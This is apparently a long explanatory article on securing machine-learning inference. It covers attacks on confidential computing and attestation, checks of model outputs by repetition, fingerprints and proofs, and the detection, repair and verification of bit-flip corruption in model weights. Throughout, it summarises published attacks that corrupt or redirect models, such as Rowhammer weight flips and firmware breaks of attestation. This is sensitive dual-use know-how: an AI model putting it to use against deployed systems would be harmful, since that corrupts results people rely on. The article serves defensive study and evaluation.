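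Intel recommended a stronger memory mode, with cryptographic integrity checks, to defend against redirection attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop could still forge a TDX measurement in that mode, but the mode blocked DDRop's other main TDX attack, which switched a victim's machine into debug mode to read its memory.

A proper repair needs new hardware, because an update can't change the encryption engine in existing chips, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues. SGX on older consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that protection on servers so that SGX could cover 1 TB.

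The vendors' position is consistent, and it suits a customer who worries about hackers and curious administrators but trusts the data centre's physical security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably points out that it is harder to install a board in a guarded data centre. But providers sell these products as protection from the cloud provider itself, which controls access to the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as ways to reach the hardware. Anyone relying on confidential computing should state in their threat model the assumption that the operator's staff may control the software but cannot open the server.

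The clinic can also limit which genuine chips it accepts reports from. Chuang and colleagues describe deployments that accept only certain processors known to be in secure places, or that verify the processor's location, an idea that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops for confidential virtual machines. A short list of accepted processors would have stopped the impersonator in the garage, whose key comes from some other chip. It won't help if the board is in the clinic's own server.

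### Breaks that need no visit

AMD can't exclude the software attacks of 2026 from its threat model. A protected virtual machine on an AMD server depends on a table that records who owns each page of memory. A separate security processor fills in this table at start-up. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which malicious motherboard firmware misroutes the security processor's memory requests so that its writes are lost. The security processor reports success even though the table was never set up. The host can then read or change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

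The Fabricked attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's threat model treats the firmware involved as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 server processors, and AMD has issued firmware updates for those and for two earlier generations.

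In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same routing system. This one sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass and the table is again useless. Two attacks on the same mechanism within five months suggest that fixing one gives little assurance against the next.

A stolen root secret is harder to repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which a third-generation EPYC (Milan) processor derives its attestation keys. Each firmware version has a different key, so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware can't pass for an updated one. Someone with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, and the clinic's check in step 4 would then accept an outdated machine as up to date.

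Confidential GPUs inherit all this, because the GPU's evidence reaches the clinic through a program on the CPU. The work described on these 2026 pages doesn't include a direct break of the H100's or B200's confidential mode. In a threat model, I would still treat that mode as no stronger than the CPU next to it.

### Checking the answer instead of the machine

The alternative is to check what the machine returns instead of trusting it. This can catch a flipped bit, a doctored library or a provider who secretly swaps in a cheaper model. It doesn't protect privacy, because the provider still sees the input, such as an X-ray.

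**Repeating the computation** on independent hardware is the simplest check. The clinic sends the same image to two providers and compares the answers. A flipped bit at one won't appear at the other, but both will make the same mistake if they use the same backdoored model or compiler.

Checking everything doubles the cost, so the clinic might repeat only a random share p of its requests. If the machine gives m wrong answers, the chance of catching at least one is

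1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If the clinic repeats a random 1% of requests, it has about a 95% chance of catching a provider who cheats 300 times, but only a 1% chance of catching an attacker who changes one patient's result. Spot checks therefore work better against a provider who cheats often than against a targeted attack, and the clinic should repeat every request where a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

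Rounding also makes machines that run the right model give slightly different results. For a classifier, the clinic can allow a small tolerance, so that 0.9312 and 0.9309 count as equal. Text is harder to compare because rounding can decide which of two words with almost the same score the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

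That fixes the order on one type of processor. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) fixes it across different types, which makes it possible to settle disputes with little computation. When two providers disagree, a referee asks both for their intermediate results and searches for the first difference by repeated halving. This takes about 20 rounds for a million operations, and the referee then repeats only the disputed operation. The scheme needs at least one honest provider.

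**Fingerprints of intermediate values** let a checker test which model produced an answer without reproducing the provider's arithmetic exactly. In *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer just before each word is chosen, and sends them in compressed form with the answer. The checker runs the model the provider claims to have used on the finished text and compares the values, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than generating the text again because a model can process all the words of a finished text at once but must generate new ones one at a time.

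For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the uncompressed values. In the published tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms across several types of GPU.

Two kinds of attacker could still get past the fingerprint check. A provider could generate the text with a small model and then have the correct model process it, which would produce the right values even though the correct model didn't generate the text. An attacker could also flip a bit in the output layer, which comes after the point where the values are recorded, so the flip can change the words and leave the fingerprint intact.

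*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) has the provider and the checker share the random seed that the model uses to pick words. The checker can then predict nearly every word, and too many mismatches mean that something has changed. The method needs no fingerprint, and it detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It could detect a single flipped bit that alters one answer only if somebody checks that answer. Any tolerance for mismatches also leaves some room for an attacker who can keep the changes small.

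**Cryptographic proofs** let the clinic check an answer without running the model again. The clinic first fixes the weights with a commitment, a short value that nobody can later match to different weights. The provider then returns each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the given input, which the clinic can verify without a GPU or a copy of the model.

Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it, as matrix multiplication shows. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed product C by picking a vector r of random zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3n² multiplications. If C has a single wrong entry, a trial misses it only when the entry of r that multiplies it is zero. This happens half the time, so 20 independent trials all miss the error about once in a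 million. For n = 4,096, one trial takes about 1/1,365 as many multiplications as computing the product.

In *Slalom* (2018), Tramèr and Boneh used this test to offload matrix arithmetic from a small trusted environment to an untrusted GPU. Image classifiers ran 6 to 20 times faster this way than entirely inside the trusted environment.

A proof that covers the whole model takes far longer to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was under 200 KB. A modern GPU runs the pass itself in about a second or less, so proving it takes at least hundreds of times as long. *zkGPT* (2025) proved a pass through GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. At these speeds, a clinic could wait for a proof of a disputed result, but proofs would be too slow for a live conversation.

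These systems replace floating-point numbers with scaled integers, so every processor gets exactly the same result. The clinic then has to test the integer version of its model, because the proof covers only that version.

| Protection | Whom or what the clinic still trusts | Measured cost | Known break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU or server | The operator; its own programs | No general figure; depends on idle time | *GPUBreach*, from a compromised program on the same machine |
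| GPU partitions | The operator; circuits that all partitions share | No figure | *PAGE404*, on Grace Hopper |
| IOMMU | The operating system and drivers | No figure | *GPUBreach*; *Thunderhammer* in principle |
| Signatures and reproducible builds | The signer, the source code and the compiler | No figure | A malicious but validly signed file; a backdoor in a shared compiler |
| Measured start-up | The firmware and the operator | No figure | Any change to memory after loading |
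| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | Chip makers, firmware, anyone who can open the server | Under 7% for most queries on an H100 | TEE.fail and DDRop with a board; Fabricked and *Mior* in software |
| Attestation | The chip's secret key; the source of the expected measurement | No figure | Stolen keys, forged measurements, diverted connections |
| Repeating on independent hardware | At least one honest provider; any software both use | 100% if every request is repeated; about 60% more time for repeatable arithmetic in one test | The same fault in both copies |
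| Fingerprints | A checker with the right weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the checker's own run | Text from a different model; a fault in the output layer |
| Cryptographic proofs | The proof software and whoever committed to the weights | Up to 15 minutes for 13 billion weights | No general break; errors in the proof software are possible |

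## Detecting and tolerating a corrupted model

Attestation doesn't show changes made after loading, so the clinic needs another way to detect changed weights, or a model that keeps working after some of them have changed. Plain checksums can detect many of these changes with little computation. The more elaborate defences cover cases that checksums miss or help an owner who has no clean copy of the weights, but several of them work only if the attacker doesn't know about them.

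### Checksums over the weights

Weights shouldn't change between updates, so the clinic can hash them when it loads the model and again at intervals. *HASHTAG*, a 2021 system cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), uses hash signatures to detect faults while the model is in use.

Most of the cost is in reading the memory. Suppose the model takes up 40 GB and the GPU can read its memory at 768 GB per second. One full check then takes at least

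40 / 768 = 0.052 seconds,

or 52 milliseconds, and longer if the GPU computes the hash more slowly than it reads. A large language model serving a single user typically reads nearly all its weights for every token, so a check moves about as much data as one extra token does.

A corrupted model keeps serving until the next check. The table assumes that the clinic processes 20 images a second.

| Time between checks | Share of memory time | Wrong answers before detection, at most |
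|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.09% | 1,200 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 second | 5.2% | 20 |

Checking every 10 seconds seems reasonable for most owners. This catches a change after five seconds on average, unless the attacker can time the change to fall just after a check.

A checksum that only adds up the weights can miss an attack. An attacker could flip one bit that raises a weight by 64 and another that lowers a different weight by 64, and the sum would stay the same. A cryptographic hash prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same hash. The clinic also has to keep the correct hash somewhere the attacker can't reach.

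Hashing the weights in blocks of 1 MB makes repair faster, because a mismatch identifies the block to reload from a trusted copy. A 40 GB model has 40,000 such blocks, and at 32 bytes each their hashes take up only 1.3 MB.

A checksum of the weights can't detect a fault in the program or in a single calculation. An attacker who controls GPU memory, as in *GPUBreach*, could also restore the correct weights just before each check, or alter the checking code. Checking at random times makes the first attack harder but doesn't prevent the second.

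Specialised hardware could check each weight whenever the processor reads it, which would remove the delay. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, designed such a circuit for a small accelerator. By their estimate, it detects every single-bit flip, adds 0.41% to the chip's area and never makes the processor wait. The circuit would have to be built into a new chip, so it wouldn't protect the GPU the clinic rents now.

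### A small checker network

*DeepDyve*, the defence by Li and colleagues in which a small network checks a larger one, can also notice faults in calculations. Its computing cost has two parts:

overhead = (cost of checker / cost of main network) + share of inputs on which they disagree.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two networks agree on 91.62% of images when nothing is wrong. The other 8.38% trigger unnecessary reruns. The checker adds about 0.8%, bringing the total overhead to 9.18%. Li and colleagues reduced this slightly by letting the checker treat some easily confused classes as one.

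The table gives their results when all mistakes count as equally serious. "Noticed" means the checker disagreed with a wrong answer caused by a fault.

| Images | Classes | Overhead | Noticed, random flips | Noticed, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 36.8% | 83.0% | over 99.9% |

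Li and colleagues summarise their results as removing 90% of the risk for about 10% overhead. This understates the result for traffic signs and overstates it for the other three datasets under random flips. On CIFAR-100 they did remove about 90% of the risk for 10% overhead, but only by protecting the quarter of classes that the main network recognises most precisely. Some of the random-flip figures also differ by up to 6.5 percentage points between two parts of the paper.

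Deliberately chosen bit flips were easier to detect because they changed the network's internal values more. But the attack tested was meant to make the model fail broadly and was not designed around the checker. An attacker who wanted only a few subtle errors might be harder to detect.

The last column also measures detection, not repair. *DeepDyve* reruns the model after a disagreement and relies on the fault not recurring, but a rerun won't correct a weight that stays altered in memory. Reloading the weights after every disagreement would be wasteful, since one image in twelve on CIFAR-10 would trigger an unnecessary reload. The clinic could instead watch for runs of disagreements. If the images are independent, an intact model should produce six disagreements in a row only about once in three million tries. This check would reveal a collapsed model within seconds, but it would miss an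 altered result for one patient.

The checker is also software on the same machine, so an attacker can corrupt it. Li and colleagues point out that a faulty checker alone slows the system but doesn't make it less accurate, because the system accepts the main network's second answer. To get a wrong answer accepted without a rerun, the attacker has to make both networks agree on it. Li and colleagues estimate that random faults in both would produce the same class 8.9% of the time with ten classes and 0.49% with 200. These low odds don't help much against an attacker who can push both networks towards a chosen class, or who alters the comparison so that it always returns a match.

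One proposal is to run the checker in a trusted execution environment, which is practical because the checker is a small network. *BARE-AI* (2026) instead detects bit flips with performance monitors built into the chip, on the argument that these don't share the weights' attack surface.

A check that needs much less computation raises an alarm when a value inside the network goes more than 10% beyond its normal range. In the same tests on 8-bit models, it detected only 3% to 13% of the errors from random bit flips, because a flip in an 8-bit weight rarely produces an enormous value. Against bit flips chosen by an attacker, it detected 0.1% of errors on traffic signs and 99.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

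### Making damaging bits harder to find

Attackers usually search for damaging bits by ranking weights by their gradients, so some defences try to distort that ranking. NeuroPots, presented at USENIX Security in 2023, adds decoy neurons. A weight's gradient is proportional to the value the weight multiplies. If a decoy neuron's output is five times as large, the weights that receive it have five times the gradient, all else being equal, and move up the attacker's list. The defender monitors only the decoys and replaces them with clean copies if they change. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) report in *BitFlipScope* that this can restore a model's accuracy to 90%.

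Decoys work only if the attacker targets them. An attacker who has the defended model can exclude neurons with unusually large outputs from the search for bits to attack. An attacker who searched the original public model has never seen the decoys and will probably target other bits.

Forget and Rewire, a 2024 defence for transformers (the type of network behind most language models), splits the contribution of each important weight between that weight and an unimportant one. Suppose an important weight of 0.8 multiplies an input x, while a nearby weight contributes almost nothing. The defender disconnects the unimportant weight from its own input, connects it to x, and sets both weights to 0.4. The sum is still 0.8x. Flipping the sign of one weight now reduces the sum to zero, whereas flipping the original would have given −0.8x, so the attacker needs more flips to do the same damage. Karamat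 and colleagues report a performance drop of no more than 2%, but don't say whether the drop comes from the defence itself or from an attack on the defended model.

Aegis (2023) adds small classifiers after several of the network's layers and chooses among them at random for each input, so inputs exit the network at different layers. In a 20-layer network with equally likely exits after layers 5, 10 and 20, a bit flip in layer 15 would affect only a third of the inputs. An attacker who knows this can target layer 2, which every input passes through, so Aegis also trains the added classifiers on simulated bit flips. Early exits save computation but may be less accurate, so tests of this defence should include its accuracy on clean inputs with the random exits on.

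Another approach is to train the whole model to tolerate altered weights. Training normally looks for weights θ with a low loss L(θ). The more cautious version looks for

min over θ of max over d in S of L(θ + d),

where d is a change to the weights and S is the set of changes the defender wants to withstand. At each step, the training program estimates the worst change in S, measures the loss with that change applied, and adjusts θ to reduce it. Finding the change takes at least one extra gradient calculation, so each step costs about twice as much or more. *LEAN* (2026) cites several papers on making networks tolerate bit errors, including one from 2023 that learns the range of the quantized weights.

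The result depends on which weight changes S includes. If S allows every weight to move by up to 0.01, it includes a million tiny changes at once but excludes the single 8-bit flip discussed earlier, which moved one weight by 0.128. In FP16, a flip can multiply a weight by 65,536, and no useful training bound would allow a change that large. S should therefore contain actual bit flips in the format the model will use. Rahaman and colleagues note that retraining also needs training data and can't restore the original weights after an attack.

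With any of these defences, the attacker may still succeed by flipping different bits. Testing the Qwen model described earlier with only the sign-flip search would have suggested that it needed no defence, but a different search found a single bit flip that ruined it.

### Repairing the damage

Rahaman and colleagues correct altered weights with a code related to but stronger than the one in ECC memory. To avoid using extra memory, they hide the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in layers that tolerate small changes. The check bits protect the highest bits of weights in the most sensitive layers. In the language-model version, one codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights, and the decoder can correct up to 12 errors in it. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword.

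An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, and so at most 12 per codeword. The decoder fixes all of them, however many weights the attacker hits. An attacker who flips two high bits in each of seven weights causes 14 errors, which is more than the decoder can fix. But without the key, the attacker doesn't know which seven weights to choose.

The team tested this against several published attacks. *SilentStriker* lowered the MMLU score of a Llama model with eight billion weights from 70.0% to 37.0%, and the correction restored it to 70.0%. An attacker who knew the code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as they would without the defence. This is stronger evidence than most defences here have, though nobody outside the team has yet confirmed these results.

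Rahaman and colleagues also report almost no loss of accuracy when 12% of bits are wrong. This result is less convincing because they assume that errors hit only the protected layers and not the layers that hold the check bits. A codeword has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits. At a 12% error rate, the protected bits contain 5.8 errors on average, well within the decoder's limit of 12. If the check bits had errors at the same rate, the whole codeword would contain 16.3 on average and the decoder would usually fail. Rowhammer produces far fewer errors than this, so the assumption matters more for chips that run at very low voltage. The key is a bigger concern for the clinic, because the machine needs it to decode the weights and an attacker who can read all the machine's memory may find it.

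*BitFlipScope* is for an owner who discovers that a language model is damaged but has no clean copy. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to the values it receives:

output = input + a × (the block's contribution),

where a is normally 1. Karamat and colleagues set a to eight values between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and record how much the model's loss changes. A damaged block stands out because making its contribution larger or smaller changes the loss far more than usual. For 32 blocks, this takes 256 runs over a small set of test questions, though two values per block, or 64 runs, seemed to be enough.

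They then set a to zero for the damaged block, which removes its contribution.

| Model | MMLU before the flip | After one flip | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

The method found the right block in all eight cases, four in each model. But the repaired models were still 10 and 13 percentage points worse than the originals, whereas replacing the altered weights from a clean copy restored full accuracy. Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing a large model with its clean copy is often impractical because moving the data takes too long. Comparing block hashes avoids moving most of the data, so *BitFlipScope* is mainly useful to someone who kept neither a clean copy nor the hashes.

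The experiments also used flips that ruined the model. A flip that changes one answer would hardly affect the average loss, so the method would probably miss it.

LM-Fix, another repair method for language models, checks for damage by running a fixed test input through the model and comparing the result with a stored one. It can then reconstruct the altered weights from extra stored data, which increases memory use by up to 5%. Karamat and colleagues point out that a single test input may leave some weights unused. For example, if a neuron outputs zero for that input, the attacker can change the weights that multiply its output without changing the test result.

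### What formal verification can prove

A verifier tries to prove that no bit flips within a stated limit can change the answer. Suppose four weights all equal 3, stored as the 4-bit integer 0011, and each multiplies an input of 1. The score is 12, and any positive score means "yes". The worst single flip hits a leading bit, which counts for −8, and turns one weight into −5. The score falls to 4, which is still positive, so no single flip can change the answer for that input. Two such flips would lower the score to −4 and change the answer.

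*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a program for checking small networks with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. It tries to prove that every input in a given small region keeps the same class if an attacker alters up to four bits in any one weight or bias. It first treats the altered value as an unknown number within a range and calculates how far the outputs could move. If this estimate is too rough to settle the question, it solves an exact but slower optimisation problem.

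The largest network checked in full had 129,900 parameters (weights and biases) and classified handwritten digits. With a limit of one hour per task, the program settled 306 of 360 tasks, proving 296 safe and finding a damaging change in the other 10. Tests on networks with up to 6.06 million parameters covered only about 100 weights per layer, so they prove nothing about the remaining weights.

The results were worse for 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Of 165 tasks, the program proved 14 safe, found a damaging change in 133 and ran out of time on 18, though the first stage had cleared at least 98% of the parameters for every property tested. A few vulnerable parameters are enough to prevent a proof, but the owner then has a short list of weights to protect first.

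Extending such proofs to two altered parameters is much harder. A network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs, roughly 65,000 times as many cases as there are single parameters. The first stage took about 34 minutes per task on networks of this size when the inputs could also vary. At the same speed per case, checking every pair would take around four years. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on several parameters to future work, and their proof also doesn't cover flips in the quantization steps.

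Verification should be harder when the weights can vary as well as the inputs, because the verifier then has to multiply unknowns by each other instead of by fixed weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this problem is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for very simple networks whose other verification problems have efficient solutions. The proof concerns weights that vary continuously, so it doesn't rule out faster methods for bit flips, which allow only a finite set of values. But a 14-billion-weight language model has about 100,000 times as many weights as the largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full, and a proof for even one altered weight at that size seems far off.

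### Errors without an attacker

Most of the corruption that a detector encounters will not be caused by an attacker. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) defines silent data corruption as faults that produce wrong computations without triggering a detectable error. Chip defects often cause it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such errors get past error-correcting codes and, though rare, can substantially harm a training run.

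Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the accidental bit flips it saw in the past. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs would therefore contain about ten faulty ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the same rate for Meta's machines and says to expect an event every one to two weeks in large training runs. That estimate is second-hand and omits the size of the run, so it is only a rough guide.

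Ordinary chip defects often affect calculations but leave the stored weights intact, so a checksum over the weights won't reveal them. Running the same input again on the same chip may not help either, because a permanent defect can produce the same error twice. *DeepDyve*'s assumption that faults don't recur is therefore doubtful for these defects as well as for altered weights.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta repeats a training step and compares checksums of the results. If the checksums differ, all the GPUs in that machine compare results with one another, and the system takes the whole machine out of service if one GPU's result differs from all the others. The check caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip maker's own tool when run on machines before they joined the training fleet.

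Researchers often test detectors with single-bit flips, but real faults tend to corrupt values in more varied ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number". A detector tested only on single-bit flips may therefore miss many of the errors that occur in use.

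Accidental bit flips are so common that an alarm alone is weak evidence of an attack. The position of the altered bit is stronger evidence. In the 14-billion-weight BF16 model, for example, an accidental flip has only about a one in six billion chance of hitting one of Guo and colleagues' 40 critical bits. The clinic should therefore save the corrupted block before reloading the weights, so that somebody can check whether an attacker would have chosen the altered bit.

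### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence against weight corruption needs an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. Researchers can run most of this test in software:

1. **Attack the defended model.** The attacker gets the final weights, the defence's code and a copy to practise on. A key stays secret only if the threat model says that the attacker can't read it.
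2. **Change the attacker's goal.** The search should look for flips that do damage without raising an alarm. Against *DeepDyve*, it could look for flips that make the main network copy the checker's ordinary mistakes, since the two networks would then agree. Li and colleagues dismiss a similar attack because the attacker would have to recognise suitable inputs as they arrive. But an attacker who makes a lasting change to the weights can do all of that work beforehand.
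3. **State the flip budget.** The tester should report the damage at, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 flips. Needing 23 times as many flips is good protection if the attacker can manage five, but less so if the attacker has thousands to choose from.
4. **Use positions that could really flip.** At the rate *GPUThor* reported for the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 is weak. The tester can mark that share of bits at random, give each a fixed direction, and let the attacker choose only among them. Many random draws are necessary, because an attacker can move the model around in memory.
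5. **Measure the cost without an attack.** This includes accuracy on clean inputs, speed and memory, all with the defence switched on.
6. **Measure the detection delay.** The number of wrong answers users receive before the alarm is more informative than the number of seconds. The tester should also include the time needed to reload the weights.
7. **Count false alarms over a long period.** If a test of n clean runs produces none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Karamat and colleagues report no false alarms on a clean model but give the number of runs only as "N", so their result sets no limit on the rate. A check every 10 seconds runs 8,640 times a day. With one false alarm per million checks, the clinic's single server would raise about three a year, but a company with 10,000 servers would get 86 a day, and its staff would soon stop looking at them.

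## Deciding what a robustness study should cover

Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works can take weeks. Some people would call that time wasted when the attacker can reach the machine. They argue that anyone who controls the computer can replace the model's answer, so researchers who study models should leave the machine to systems security.

### The case for leaving the machine out

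Suppose an attacker has administrator rights on a clinic's server and wants its model to miss one patient's tumour. They could search the model's billions of bits for a few that change this patient's result and no others, or they could edit the software that sends the result. The second method works on any model, needs no gradients and produces exactly the result the attacker wants. A defence inside the model won't help, because the attacker can switch it off.

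Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument about manipulated inputs in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Many papers had studied attackers who fool a self-driving car with tiny changes to a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They argued that if the attacker has an easier route to the goal, researchers may be studying the wrong threat model. They also wanted threat models in which neither side always wins. An attacker with full control of the machine always wins, which leaves little for a robustness study to measure.

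Some published threat models are open to this objection. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) considers an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no data and can't run the model. It lists a rootkit, malicious software that hides in the operating system, as one route to such access. Someone with a rootkit could normally run the model too, or rewrite its answers. Rowhammer, another route on the list, fits the restrictions better.

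The proposed remedies for GPU Rowhammer have also shifted from the model to the system. *GPUHammer* called for both system protections and models that tolerate bit flips. *GPUBreach* proposes only system protections, which would protect a bank's database as well as a model. It suggests keeping page tables away from users' data, making the driver check what the GPU sends it, and adding codes that detect tampering with page tables.

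### The case for keeping it in

Many attackers can tamper with part of a machine learning system but can't directly replace its answers. A supplier can publish a model that misbehaves after compression but may never have access to the server that runs it. An employee may have permission to upload weights but not to edit the serving software.

Changing the model can also be harder to detect than controlling its output directly. To falsify one patient's result in the serving software, the attacker has to leave a program on the server that recognises the patient's request. A targeted change to the weights makes the model itself recognise the request, so no extra program has to run. If the attacker changes the weights file, the change also survives restarts, unlike a bit flipped in memory, and spreads to every server that loads the file.

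Finally, the attacker may have access to one machine but want to attack another. Someone who buys a security camera and extracts its model's weights can use them to design a disguise that fools a camera running the same model in a building they can't enter. Changing the output of their own camera would not affect the one in the building.

### Testing both sides on the GPU results

In 2025, Rowhammer on GPUs looked like a good example of partial access, because the attacker could flip a few bits in a model's weights and apparently do little else. By the following spring, attackers could use the same kind of flaw to control the whole computer. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of one of the 2026 attacks, described the result to TechRadar as "complete compromise of the machine" (*Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*). Researchers had underestimated the attacker's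 access because nobody had yet found this more powerful use of bit flips.

Taking control of the machine is no slower than finding a harmful bit flip in a model's weights. About one flip in 32 hits the leading exponent bit of a 16-bit weight and goes in the harmful direction. At the *GPUThor* rate of 25 flips a minute on the A6000, finding such a flip should take about 1.3 minutes. 송 (2026) reported in a Korean news article on that attack, *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*, that the time to gain administrator rights fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Those times presumably apply with ECC off, since finding usable errors with ECC on took about four days.

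The older rate gives the same ranking. *GPUHammer* found two damaging flips in about 120 hours of hammering, or one every 60 hours, while taking over the machine took 21.9 hours. These comparisons are rough, and a takeover requires more skill to develop, but Lin and colleagues have published code for both attacks.

| Setting | Changing a weight directly | Taking control | Is the model attack redundant? |
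|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 card, ECC off | Works | Works, at similar or lower cost | Mostly |
| GDDR6 card, ECC on | One silent corruption in four days of hammering | Works after several days | Yes |
| GDDR6 card, ECC off, page tables kept away from users' data | Should still work | Published page-table route blocked | No |
| HBM card | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated | Unknown |

The most interesting case is the third row, where the driver is fixed but the memory is not. If NVIDIA moved page tables out of the attacker's reach, weights would still sit next to other users' data and their bits could still flip. The attacker would again have only partial access, so defences in the model would be more useful than they are now.

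The argument about stealth has some support too. The full takeover in *GPUBreach* corrupts a message queue, so the GPU needs a reset, which an attentive operator might notice. An attacker who stops at control of GPU memory avoids the need for a reset. Lin and colleagues used that control to alter the classifiers' arithmetic library, so attackers may still find the model a useful target after they control the machine. But this does little to support putting defences in the model, because such an attacker could disable them.

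The objection is therefore mostly right for today's shared GDDR6 cards, but it doesn't apply to suppliers, employees with narrow permissions, or attackers targeting another copy of the model.

### Do real attackers do this?

The debate about realism started with attacks on inputs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. The paper then turned to data from a security company's phishing detector, which had flagged about 9,000 web pages as uncertain in one month. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The paper looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

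The sample contains only pages the detector found hard to classify, so it excludes any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The data may therefore be missing the gradient attacks that succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether attackers use gradient methods. Their evidence does show that simple methods often work, which gives attackers little reason to use harder ones.

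*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally see such a detector's gradients or send it queries, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit. This depends on the weights staying secret, which is harder to ensure when many companies run the same detector, because an attacker needs to steal the weights from only one of them.

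One reply is that attackers can find the weaknesses that gradient-based tests find without using gradients themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones. Gradient-based tests can reveal errors that this slower search would eventually find. Bit-flip attacks don't need gradients either. Most published searches rank weights by gradient, but the blind attacker simulated by Hong and colleagues damaged models without knowing anything about them.

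In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, apply the realism argument to the computing platform. They argue that conventional cyberattacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, assuming the attacker has cyber access. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, since getting access is often the hard part. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues in support, but the phishing pages in that study were also manipulated inputs, made by people with no access to the detector's server. The evidence is better support for the practicality of simple attacks in general than for that of attacks on the platform.

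Smith and Ingram also say that attackers are shifting from goals like gaining privileges to manipulating a model's outputs. The real incidents they describe don't show this shift. In late 2022, for example, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a genuine PyTorch component, torchtriton. It stole usernames, system files and the contents of users' home directories from computers that installed it. The more than 100 malicious model files found on Hugging Face in early 2024 were a way to run code.

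There seems to be no public report of anyone attacking a deployed model with a deliberate hardware fault. Sims found no reports of Rowhammer outside research, though he was writing before *GPUThor*. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an owner who finds a flipped bit will probably blame an accident and reload the weights. It is better evidence that such attacks are uncommon. Criminals who reach AI servers have easier ways to make money, such as mining cryptocurrency, as happened on Ray servers.

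### A test for inclusion

An attack on the machine belongs in a robustness study if it meets three conditions.

The attacker's access to the platform should be plausible. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers writing security papers to name at least one real system that motivates the rules they set for the attacker. For an attack on the platform, researchers should name the product, memory type and settings, and cite a demonstration of each difficult step. For example, flipping one bit on an A6000 is plausible, but flipping forty specific bits on an H100 is currently speculation.

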